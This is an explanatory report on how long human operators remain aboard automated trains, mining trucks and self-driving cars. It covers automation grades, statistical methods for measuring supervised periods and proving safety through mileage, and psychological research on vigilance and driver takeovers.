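# How long human operators stay in autonomous vehicles and machinery

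## What counts as removing the operator, and how the wait is measured

The operator of a vehicle or heavy machine is the person in or beside it who drives it or stands ready to take over. Engineers have built trains that drive themselves since the middle of the twentieth century, and self-driving mining trucks, tractors, lorries and cars in recent decades. On some systems operators stayed for a few months after the machines could drive themselves, and on others they have stayed for more than fifty years. A machine running automatically is in attended operation if a staff member is aboard or beside it, and in unattended operation if not, even if staff in a distant control room are watching it.

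Measuring the wait requires defining when it starts and ends, which is hard because an operator does several jobs and can lose one while keeping the rest.

### The operator's jobs

The train driver's work is well documented. The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator on trains without staff, reprints a list of jobs from the standard for automated urban railways. Someone or something has to set a safe route, keep trains apart, hold them to a safe speed, accelerate and brake, avoid hitting obstacles and people, work the doors, and keep people safe between the platform and the train. The list also includes putting a train into service, monitoring its condition, and dealing with fires, derailments and evacuations.

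Because they are on board, drivers also notice track defects and worsening storms, and respond to what passengers are doing. A railway that removes the driver has to find a substitute for each of these. The regulator expects an unattended train to detect its own derailment and brake, and expects passengers in every carriage to have a two-way voice link to a controller. If unattended running has stopped for more than 24 hours, a train that has staff on board or carries no passengers must cover the whole line to check that it is clear before unattended passenger service resumes.

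SAE, the engineering body whose levels of driving automation the car industry uses, divides road driving into six tasks: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures (SAE, 2021). It treats the "fallback" as a separate function. The fallback is either driving on by hand or bringing the vehicle to a safe stop when something breaks or the vehicle reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle. Once nobody aboard is driving, whoever runs the fleet takes on further duties, including handling breakdowns and answering to the police and emergency services.

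The operator's tasks are different again off the road. A mining truck has to line up under a shovel and tip its load, and a tractor driver minds the plough or sprayer as well as the steering. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) points out that existing definitions of automation levels deal only with road traffic and the driving task, so they fit such machines poorly.

Automation takes over these jobs bit by bit. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver steers and watches the road. If the car also has a system that keeps it in its lane, the driver has less steering to do but still has to watch the road. On many metros, the equipment starts the train, runs it to the next station and stops it at the right point on the platform, while the driver looks out for people on the track and closes the doors.

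Railways also separate driving from protection. The European Union's rail agency, ERA (2024), does not class automatic train operation, the equipment that drives, as a safety-critical system. It assigns the safety requirements to other systems, such as the European signalling system ETCS. Automatic train protection, the fail-safe layer that stops a train before it can overspeed or enter occupied track, works whether a person or a computer is driving. A fault in the driving equipment should therefore be more likely to delay a train than to kill someone. However, the protection layer does not detect a person who has fallen onto the rails, and on an open road no comparable system can override the driving software. The separation of driving from protection is one reason railways could automate driving early and still keep someone in the cab to look ahead.

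### Two scales that do not line up

Railways sort automatic trains by Grade of Automation (GoA), from GoA0, driving on sight, to GoA4, with no staff aboard. SAE defines six levels for road vehicles, from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, with a driver supervising throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within stated conditions, and a person need not watch the road but must take over when the system asks. SAE compares this readiness to being able to notice a fire alarm without monitoring it. At Level 4 the system also performs the fallback, so it must reach a safe stop without human help. Level 5 removes the limit on conditions.

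| Railway grade | Who does what | Closest SAE level | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | The driver does everything, on sight | 0 | Little difference |
| GoA1 | The driver drives; automatic train protection steps in | 0 | Protection counts towards the railway grade; SAE leaves momentary interventions, such as emergency braking, outside its levels |
| GoA2 | Equipment accelerates and brakes; a driver supervises | 1 or 2 | Rails do the steering, so the difference between Levels 1 and 2 disappears |
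| GoA3 | Equipment drives and watches the track; an attendant is aboard | 3 or 4 | SAE has no category for an attendant |
| GoA4 | No staff aboard | 4 | Doors and evacuation lie outside SAE's driving task |
| None | | 5 | A train never leaves its line |

Sources differ on who controls acceleration and braking at GoA2. The table that the Office of Rail and Road reprints assigns both to staff, whereas *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) assigns them to the equipment. Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, also describes the train as driving and stopping automatically once the driver has started it. A note under the regulator's table probably explains the difference, since it allows equipment to carry out a job for which staff remain responsible. Sources also differ on who handles emergencies at GoA4. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* counts all emergency functions as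 automated, while the regulator's table allows control-room staff to handle them, alone or together with the system, so an unattended train may still depend on staff elsewhere.

GoA3 is the hardest grade of train automation to compare with cars. A GoA3 train has no driver but cannot run without a staff member aboard. SAE defines a passenger as someone in a vehicle who has no role in operating it, which would include an employee who rides along only to help customers. The SAE level would be the same with or without that employee, but removing the employee would lower the wage bill and leave less help available in a fire.

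An SAE level does not show whether someone is sitting at the wheel. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns levels by the role the design gives each party, regardless of what people do in practice, so a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. Prototypes at Levels 3 to 5 often carry a safety driver, a person at the controls who can take over. SAE covers safety drivers' training in a separate document, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020). *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), a Streetsblog USA opinion piece, describes how a company testing a Level 3, 4 or 5 prototype can try to avoid regulatory oversight by calling it Level 2, on the ground that a human is supervising it.

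A vehicle can also be called driverless while it still has a human operator. SAE's definition of "driverless operation" covers a Level 3 vehicle with nobody at the wheel and a remote member of staff ready to drive it. In remote assistance, by contrast, the remote human only advises the vehicle, which continues to drive itself.

Railway grades are weaker evidence for older lines because, according to *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), the industry drew up the scale long after the first GoA2 and GoA3 systems were running, so those lines were graded retrospectively. The choice of grade can make a large difference to the measured wait. The Office of Rail and Road puts London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, at GoA3 because staff travel on the trains, but adds that its designers made it capable of unattended running and that it could technically operate at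 GoA4. The wait there would have ended on opening day if it were measured by capability.

### Four milestones

Dates of service are a safer measure than labels. Four dates matter, and they can be far apart. On a hypothetical metro line, trains began to drive themselves in 2000. In 2016 the owner installed new signalling and platform screen doors, which open only when a train is behind them, and put attendants on the trains to watch the new equipment.

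| Milestone | What has to happen | Year on the invented line |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored automatic running | Machines regularly drive themselves in service with a human monitor aboard | 2000 |
| First unattended run | One machine completes a run with no staff aboard | 2017, an empty train at night |
| Routine unattended service | Ordinary work goes on, week after week, with no staff aboard | 2018, on Sundays |
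| All service unattended | The last attended machine in the domain stops running | 2020 |

The wait on this line can accurately be given as one, two or twenty years, depending on the start and end points. The owner's press office could count two years of supervision, from the new signalling in 2016 to the Sunday service of 2018. A trade union could count the twenty years from 2000 to 2020, when staff rode on self-driving trains. Counting from the new signalling to the empty night train gives one year.

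The most useful single figure is the supervised period, which runs from the first regular automatic operation with a human monitor to the first routine unattended service in the same domain. On the invented line it is eighteen years. Early test runs don't count because they are scattered and often go unrecorded. A single unattended run does not end the period, because a company can arrange one at a quiet hour on a track its staff have just inspected, and that is little evidence of how the system performs in ordinary service. Moving the monitor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat does not end it either, because a staff member is still aboard. Measuring until the last attended machine is gone can add years that are due more to a few old vehicles awaiting replacement than to doubts about automation.

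The invented line's wait was eighteen years, counting the years before it had platform doors, because passengers made the same journeys through the same tunnels before and after the doors were added. There is some case for restarting the clock in 2016, since the doors keep people off the track and so remove a hazard the driver used to watch for. That would make the wait two years, which is how long the final equipment needed watching, while eighteen years is how long people accompanied automatic trains. Both figures are worth giving where they exist. A line that opens unattended has no such history apart from its trial running, so it should not be averaged with converted lines, which are a different undertaking.

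### Waits that have not ended

Systems that still carry an operator have a start date but no end date. London's Victoria line, for example, has run automatically since 1968 and still has an operator in the cab. Leaving these cases out lowers the average wait, because the longest waits are the most likely to be unfinished.

Suppose seven lines have begun monitored automatic running. Three switched to unattended service after 2, 4 and 6 years. The other four still carry operators 3, 10, 20 and 50 years after they began. The average wait for the three completed cases is 4 years. If the other four lines removed their operators tomorrow, the average for all seven would be 95 ÷ 7, or about 13.6 years. The true average is higher because those operators will stay longer than that.

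Statisticians call the unfinished cases censored, and medical researchers have long had a way of using them, because patients are often still alive when a trial ends. The Kaplan–Meier estimator works through the completed waits in order. At each one it multiplies the share of lines still attended by the fraction of lines, among those under observation for at least that long, that stayed attended:

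- At 2 years, one line of seven drops its staff, and the share still attended is 6/7, or 86%.
- At 4 years, five lines remain under observation, since one has been running for only 3 years. One of the five drops its staff: 6/7 × 4/5 = 69%.
- At 6 years, one of the remaining four does so: 69% × 3/4 = 51%.

The data show no further removals after that, so the estimate stays at 51%. More than half of the lines are still attended at six years, so there is no median wait to report, although the average for the same seven lines is four years.

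The method assumes that, from any given point, unfinished cases will end at the same rate as the others, but they may not. An old line with curved platforms and no room for doors may keep its operators indefinitely, and a company may close before it ever runs without safety drivers. Unfinished cases affect young industries most. A service that began monitored running in 2020 cannot have a completed wait of more than six years by 2026, so any early average for that industry comes from its quickest members.

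### Small domains

A company can also shorten the wait by choosing an easier place to run. An automated system's operating domain, which SAE calls the operational design domain, is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is allowed to run. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a lorry that carries parts by day along one prescribed route from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

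SAE observes that Level 4 vehicles have existed for many decades as people movers and airport shuttles. These run on a fixed course, protected from the weather, behind barriers that keep everyone else out. A Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather has to meet a much higher technical standard, although its level number is lower. Vehicles first ran without an operator several decades ago, but that date is therefore of almost no use to a taxi company.

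*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, treats a level together with an operating domain as the developer's promise to the public. A developer that states only the level promises very little. A narrow domain does not necessarily mean the technology is weak, since SAE notes that a manufacturer may set the limits for commercial reasons such as revenue or risk management.

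Unattended running in a small domain shows that the vehicle can stop safely after a fault, that a control room can look after it, and that an authority was willing to permit it. It does not show how the vehicle copes with hazards it would meet only in a larger domain. Amsterdam's metro trains can reverse without a driver at the ends of the line but carry one along the rest of the route. Where a train passes between an unattended area and one with a lower grade of automation, the Office of Rail and Road expects technical systems and operating rules to manage the change.

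The wait should therefore be measured separately for each domain. If a company has run robotaxis without operators in one district for years and then puts human monitors back aboard to try motorways, a second supervised period begins. The two periods are not independent, because the company brings its software and its staff's experience to the motorway. A short second wait after a long first one is evidence about that company's progress, but a poor guide to how long a newcomer would need on the same motorway.

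## How much driving it takes to prove the operator is not needed

A company that wants to end the supervised period has to show that its vehicles are safe enough without an operator. The most direct method is to drive them a long distance and count the crashes. But serious crashes are rare even with human drivers, so a good record over a short distance proves very little.

### The zero-crash calculation

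Suppose crashes of some kind happen at random, at a steady rate of r per mile. The chance of covering n miles without one is e^(−rn). If that chance is 5%, a fleet that crashes at rate r or faster has at most one chance in twenty of getting through n miles cleanly. When a fleet does get through, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its crash rate is below r. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives the distance:

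n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

To show that it crashes less than once in a million miles, a fleet has to drive about three million miles without a crash.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, makes an almost identical calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. More recent death rates give similar distances. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10, which would require 272 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require 294 million miles, though the second half of the year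 is usually deadlier.

Fatal crashes are a better unit than deaths because the formula treats events as independent, and one crash can kill several people. *Quick Facts 2024*, another NHTSA publication, reports 36,297 fatal crashes in 2024. NHTSA estimates that Americans drove 3,294 billion miles that year, so the rate was 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the required distance is again 272 million miles.

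The required driving distance is far shorter for more common outcomes. The National Safety Council reproduces an NHTSA estimate of 1,676,700 injury crashes in 2024, or 51 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the required distance falls to 5.9 million miles. These crashes include injuries of every severity. If one in ten were serious, the distance for serious-injury crashes would be about 59 million miles.

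Kalra and Paddock converted miles into years by assuming a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would cover 21.9 million miles a year. A fleet of 3,000 would cover 657 million.

| Outcome | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one | 100 vehicles | 3,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years | 5 months |
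| Fatal crashes, 2024 | 1.10 | 272 million | 12.4 years | 5 months |
| Injury crashes, 2024 | 51 | 5.9 million | 3 months | 3 days |
| Police-reported crashes, 2024 | 188 | 1.6 million | 27 days | 21 hours |

Real cars stop to charge, clean and wait for passengers. At eight hours of driving a day, every time in the table triples.

These distances are minimums, and even a fleet safer than human drivers can easily fail the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of covering 272 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. One fatal crash raises the required distance to about 430 million miles, and a second raises it to about 570 million.

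Showing that the cars are better than human drivers by a particular margin takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement with 95% confidence. Driving that far would take 100 cars 500 years, or 3,000 cars 17 years. If the death rate were only 5% lower, the distance would be 215 billion miles. Demonstrating a 20% improvement in the rate of reported injuries would take 161 million miles, which 3,000 cars could cover in three months.

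The required distance also depends on the human benchmark. By NHTSA's estimates, the death rate per 100 million miles in the first quarter of 2026 was 0.49 in Massachusetts and 1.60 in Mississippi, so the zero-death distance would be 611 million miles in Massachusetts and 187 million in Mississippi. The method of counting matters too, because most crash rates count a two-car collision once, while a company counts every crash involving one of its cars. The National Safety Council's figures show that 55,620 vehicles were in fatal crashes in 2024, or 1.69 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the minimum distance falls to 177 million miles.

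Kalra and Paddock calculated that one of their tests would take 100 cars 400 years. Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called this "just silly" because carmakers could put far more cars on the road. He suggested 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, which would finish the same test in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. A regulator can look back and see that most types of airliner have had few accidents, but at certification it has to judge whether a new type will be one of the exceptions. Without operators in the cars, a huge fleet shortens the test only by exposing the public to the vehicles before anyone knows the result.

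### Miles with an operator aboard

Having an operator on board makes test driving safer, but each mile is then weaker evidence that the vehicle can do without one. Waymo (2020), the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, reported over 20 million self-driving miles on public roads, 74,000 of them without a driver. Even with no crashes, 74,000 miles would rule out only crash rates above about one per 25,000 miles. The average American vehicle is in a police-reported crash roughly once every 300,000 miles.

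Miles driven with an operator cannot simply be added, because the operator prevents some of the crashes the test is meant to count. If an operator prevents nine in every ten, the fleet crashes at a tenth of the rate it would have alone, so it needs ten times the distance, or 2.7 billion miles, to support the same claim about fatal crashes. Nobody knows the actual fraction, and it changes with how alert the operator is.

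Developers use simulation to estimate what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. They start from the recorded scene at the moment of takeover, let the software keep driving, and check whether the car would have hit anything. Waymo uses these simulations, along with large-scale replays of recorded driving, to estimate how its software would perform in deployment.

Takeovers are much more frequent than serious crashes, so engineers can learn from them long before anyone is hurt. In simulation, some takeovers turn out to have been unnecessary. But the result depends on how the simulator makes other people behave. For example, a simulated pedestrian may jump back when a real one would have frozen. To estimate deaths, engineers also need a model of how badly each simulated impact would injure someone. The estimate therefore depends on the accuracy of these models, which are hard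 to test because there are so few real fatal crashes to compare them with.

Supervised driving also gives a vehicle less practice at tasks it must handle alone once the operator is gone, such as stopping safely after a fault. Waymo says it examines a vehicle's capabilities most closely when it is about to remove the operator, because the operator will no longer be there to reduce the risk.

### New software and new cities

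All these calculations assume that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same throughout the test. Strigini accepts that this is normally untrue, but defends the calculation as a way to catch overoptimistic claims, because a claim that fails under ideal assumptions will also fail under realistic ones.

A company with 3,000 cars that released new driving software every two months would drive about 110 million miles on each version, short of the 272 million needed to prove its safety on fatal crashes. Miles driven on earlier versions should count in part, since a new version usually keeps much of the old one's behaviour, but a change that fixes one fault can introduce another.

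Insurers face a similar problem when they set a price for a city with little claims history, and they give earlier evidence partial credit. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapts their method to robotaxis. The estimate for a city is a weighted average of its own crash record and the average across all cities. In a simplified version of the model, the weight on the city's own record is

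Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1)

where N is the number of crashes recorded there and τ² measures how much crash rates vary between cities. With 50 crashes and a τ² of 0.01, Z is one third. More crashes, or bigger differences between cities, shift the weight towards local evidence.

Jang tested the approach on 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. Each city's own record received a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, so every city's estimate depended more on the shared average than on its own crashes. Sharing evidence between cities predicted crashes much better than treating each city alone. Jang also tried giving more weight to cities with similar roads and traffic, but calculated that detecting whether this helps would require about twelve cities. Waymo passed 200 million miles without a driver in February 2026, but over 90% of the miles in Jang's data came from three metropolitan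 areas and were spread over many software versions.

Some existing evidence may therefore apply to a new city, but how much is a matter of judgement. The method also relies on crash data, so it provides much more evidence about minor collisions than about deaths.

### Evidence from before the test

Software engineers knew the limits of testing long before self-driving cars. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini set them out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using the example of airliners, for which the target was an accident probability of one in a billion per hour. By the 3/r rule, one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without an accident to demonstrate this. As Strigini summarises the argument, flying before certification adds almost nothing to the confidence engineers already had.

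Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined a popular remedy, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and a vote among their outputs determines the result. This works well only if the versions rarely fail together, and at these levels of reliability an experiment to prove this would take just as impractically long.

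Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to ask how much a clean test should raise people's prior confidence. Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues later applied the same approach to Kalra and Paddock's problem. They object that the simple mileage calculation considers only a car's mileage, whereas no developer would put a car on the road without first doing a great deal of work to make it safe.

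As a simplified example, suppose a car is either ten times as safe as human drivers or only as safe as they are, and engineers think the first is 90% likely. Each fatality-free mile slightly raises the odds that the car is safer. After n such miles, those odds are 9 × e^(0.9rn) to 1, where r is the human rate of fatal crashes per mile. They reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after about 75 million miles, instead of 272 million. The engineers would need 297 million miles if they started with even odds, and none if they were already 95% sure.

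Prior evidence can shorten the test, but more of the proof then depends on that evidence. Someone still has to justify the 90%, usually with simulations, track tests and the developer's record. A sceptical regulator may value these very differently. Strigini himself says that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

### Why railway signalling can be proved by design

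Railways accept much stronger claims about automatic train protection without first proving them in operation. The highest safety level in European signalling standards allows roughly one dangerous failure in 100 million to one billion hours. To prove this in operation, 100 trains would have to run day and night for between 340 and 3,400 years without a failure.

Engineers instead argue from the design that the operator is not needed. To work out when to brake, the equipment needs only the train's position, its speed and the point where the clear track ends. Engineers also design the equipment so that common faults are safe. For example, if holding the brakes off requires a continuous electrical signal, a broken wire or a loss of power stops the train.

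Duplication then turns ordinary components into a very reliable system. Suppose two computers check the train's speed, and each makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours. The train brakes if they disagree, but detecting a disagreement can take up to an hour. Both are wrong together only if the second fails within an hour of the first, which happens at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. That is once in five billion hours. Nobody could run a test long enough to observe that rate, but testing 100 computers for about four months could support the figure of one error in 100,000 hours for each computer.

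The multiplication is valid only if the two computers fail independently. The same programming mistake in both would make it invalid, which is the problem Butler and Finelli identified. Signalling engineers address this by following strict development rules and keeping the logic small enough to check very thoroughly, sometimes by mathematical proof. The published failure rate is therefore calculated for the hardware and relies on a judgement that the software is correct.

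That judgement is much harder to make about a neural network that interprets camera images. Engineers can write down the rule for stopping before the end of clear track and check the program against it. They have no complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so they train the network on examples. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes public roads as an "open context", an environment too complex, unpredictable or changeable for designers to specify fully.

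The network is also less likely to fail safely. A broken wire applies the train's brakes, but a network that misses a pedestrian may classify the road as empty. A second network trained on similar pictures may miss the same person, so multiplying their error rates could greatly underestimate how often both fail. Different sensors help, since radar can detect things that a camera misses in the dark, but proving that they seldom fail together also takes a great many miles of driving. A train can usually stop safely on protected track, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

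Design arguments are still useful for road vehicles. Waymo's 2020 vehicles had duplicate braking and steering actuators, which engineers can analyse much as they analyse signalling equipment. Loba and colleagues want developers to build the safety argument alongside the vehicle from the earliest stage, because an argument assembled at the end tends to be shaped to fit the evidence already available. They reject the idea that a company can establish safety just by testing more after development. However, their standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is looser than a signalling engineer's numerical target.

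Fences and platform doors spare an unattended metro most of the perception problem, but a robotaxi company cannot fence off a city's streets.

### Removing operators before the proof is complete

If autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, waiting for proof means that people die in crashes the vehicles would have avoided. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, modelled how road deaths might change under different assumptions about when self-driving cars arrive and how fast they improve. They argue that judging the cars only by their safety when they are introduced can be misleading, because small early risks may lead to larger gains later.

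Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose self-driving cars took over a tenth of American driving. At the 2025 rate, about 3,660 people a year would die in that share of driving. If the cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers for two years, about 730 more people would die. If they then became twice as safe as human drivers, they would save about 1,830 lives a year. Early introduction would save lives overall as long as it brought that improvement forward by at least five months.

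That result depends on unattended service making the cars improve faster. If they would have improved just as fast with operators aboard, removing the operators early doesn't make the cars safer any sooner and causes 730 more deaths. Unattended cars probably speed up learning somewhat, because they are cheaper to run in large numbers and reveal problems that operators would have masked. But a supervised fleet also gathers data, and it allows a dangerous fault to be corrected before it kills someone.

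How dangerous the cars are at the start also matters, and limited mileage leaves this uncertain. If they were three times as dangerous as human drivers for those two years, about 14,700 more people would die, and early introduction would have to bring the improvement forward by eight years to make up for those deaths. In *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, an article that the campaign group Consumer Watchdog reposted, Kalra acknowledged that no one yet knew how to demonstrate that the cars were safer than humans. According to the article, the model leaves out hacking, which could affect many cars at once.

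Human driving may also improve in the meantime. The American death rate fell from 1.38 per 100 million miles in 2021, when it was unusually high, to 1.10 in 2025. A car 20% safer than the average driver in 2021 would have been only about as safe as the average driver in 2025. Strigini raises the ethical objection that early introduction transfers risk from future road users to present ones. The later improvements save different people from those who die in the first two years, many of whom will be pedestrians or other drivers who never chose to take part.

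A small unattended fleet limits the harm if operators turn out to be needed. If 100 cars driving day and night had fatal crashes at the human rate, they would have one about every four years, counting each crash once. At three times that rate, they would have one about every 17 months. The fleet would drive enough miles to reveal an unusually high injury rate within months, but would need more than twelve years to reach the minimum distance for assessing fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock recommend such pilot schemes, together with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Under such a scheme, the first operators leave on the basis of simulation, engineering analysis and judgement, before the fleet has driven the miles that could confirm the decision.

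## Experiments on people who watch automated machines

The safety a company loses by removing an operator depends on how many of the machine's mistakes the operator would have caught. The nine-in-ten figure in the earlier mileage example was invented. Psychologists have studied people in this role since the Second World War, first at radar screens and factory control panels and later in cars. They have found that performance varies widely with the task.

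### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar observers were missing German submarines. The observers were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mackworth reproduced the job in a laboratory. Volunteers watched a pointer, like the hand of a clock, move in regular steps over a plain white background for up to two hours. They had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once.

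The participants' accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more gradually, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on the crews of armoured vehicles. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on results could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay closer attention had no effect.

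A 10 percent fall would not by itself make a human monitor useless. But people also do worse from the start when signals are rare, come at irregular times or could appear anywhere in view, and they miss more visual signals than audible ones. A safety driver's job has all these conditions. A train driver's job at GoA2 does too, although most hazards there appear on the track ahead.

Traffic is more varied than Mackworth's pointer, but experiments have produced mixed results on whether variety helps people stay alert. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 signal sources for several hours and found little or no decline, though the volunteers missed signals throughout. Jerison used three displays and found that performance declined from the first signal. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish driving on a long, empty highway, which mostly requires waiting for something to happen,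 from driving in a city at rush hour, which requires continuous attention. This distinction suggests that a safety driver in a busy city may stay alert more easily than a train driver in a tunnel.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals over time. Signal detection theory distinguishes between sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell a signal from the background, and criterion, which is how sure the observer needs to be before reporting one. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that observers' criterion became stricter while their sensitivity held steady, whereas J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. People may also stop looking. Klein and Feltmate point out that such lapses would be hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

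The criterion matters here because it depends on how often people expect a fault. Suppose a monitor judges traffic scenes by how dangerous they feel, and dangerous scenes score on average two standard deviations higher than harmless ones. If a missed danger and a needless intervention are equally bad, the monitor should step in whenever danger is more likely than not. A monitor who follows that rule catches 76% of dangerous scenes when 36% of all scenes are dangerous, but only 17% when 2% are, despite being equally able to tell dangerous scenes from harmless ones in both cases.

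People behave somewhat like this. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, volunteers looked for an oversized disk in a row of six, and the researchers varied the share of rows containing one from 2% to 36%. Both correct detections and false alarms rose as the targets became more common. In a vehicle, missing a danger is far worse than braking needlessly. If it is 50 times as bad, the imaginary monitor should catch 84% of dangers even when only 2% of scenes are dangerous, but it would also intervene in 16% of the harmless ones. A safety driver who has seen the software handle thousands of similar scenes, or whose employer dislikes needless takeovers, may not be willing to intervene that often. Monitors are therefore likely to catch a smaller share of faults as the software improves and faults become rarer.

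### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made a broader case against relying on people to monitor machines. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes. Designers, she wrote, view human operators as unreliable and think automation should replace them. They automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be an arbitrary collection of the hardest tasks. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

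Her argument then proceeds roughly as follows:

- Manual skills fade without practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of monitoring, the expert may perform like the beginner.
- Takeovers come when something has gone wrong, so they demand more skill than ordinary operation.
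- Knowledge fades too. The first monitors of an automated plant learned by running it manually, but their successors never will.
- Good decisions depend on knowing what the process has just been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly starts without that knowledge.
- People cannot watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it. Someone then has to notice when the alarm fails.
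- If the computer was installed because it decides better or faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

She concludes that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely need to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

Some of these points apply more strongly to vehicles than others. A safety driver can see the road and understands driving, whereas a plant operator may have only instruments to show an invisible chemical reaction. But having to take over quickly is a bigger problem in a car. Bainbridge thought operators could shut down a plant manually if it could be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. If a failure could become dangerous within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought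 the plant should not be built. A car approaching a stationary lorry at speed also leaves only seconds to respond.

Her remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, simulator practice, and automatic systems that fail in an obvious way. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so for extreme situations she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. She also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Simulator training avoids that problem, and some evidence suggests it could help with vigilance. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first practise with frequent signals continue to do better after signals become rare.

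### How quickly drivers take over

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, often doing another task, while the car drives itself. The researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to take control after an alert. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the mean times from 129 studies, including only systems at SAE Level 2 or higher.

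Drivers took longer to take back control if they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. They were quicker when the situation was urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect. The practice effect makes it harder to predict real behaviour from these experiments, because a driver on the road may have gone months without needing to take over.

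*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) notes that drivers who had more time to take over generally took longer to do so and performed better. They may have used the extra seconds to look around before acting. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how much time the experimenter allowed.

The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that times varied more between drivers in studies with longer mean times. In a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) cautioned that individuals could take much longer than the study averages, and that collisions come from these slow cases. Wang and Zhou (2026) report in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* that Eriksson and Stanton found takeovers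 in non-critical situations took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

A Level 3 car has to warn its driver early enough for even the slowest drivers to respond. A safety driver in a test vehicle, like the driver of a Level 2 car, often gets no warning and has to notice the problem unaided. Most experiments don't test whether drivers notice the problem themselves. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) cites evidence that drivers on real roads take over more often on their own initiative than at the system's request, although most researchers study requested takeovers.

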